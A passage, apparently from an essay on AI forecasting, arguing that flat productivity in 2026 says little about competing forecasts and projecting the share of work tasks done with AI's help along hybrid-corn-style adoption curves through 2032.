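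Flat productivity in 2026 does little to distinguish between the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it, and so would Kokotajlo, as well as Davidson and Hadshar, who all place growth after the improvement in AI. It does count against forecasts of a surge within four years of ChatGPT. Federal civilian research took about eight years to raise productivity detectably, so seeing no gain after four years is weak evidence about what will happen later.

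The share of work tasks done with AI's help is a better measure for detecting a difference, because it should rise before productivity does. Todd forecast 12 per cent for 2027. The projections here assume that the share reaches that level at the end of the year, up from 5.7 per cent two years earlier, and follows a curve like hybrid corn's. If AI can eventually help with every task, the share would pass 20 per cent in mid-2029 and 50 per cent in late 2032. If it can help with only 30 per cent of tasks, the share would pass 20 per cent in early 2030 and level off at 30 per cent. The two curves will be hard to tell apart until growth starts to slow.
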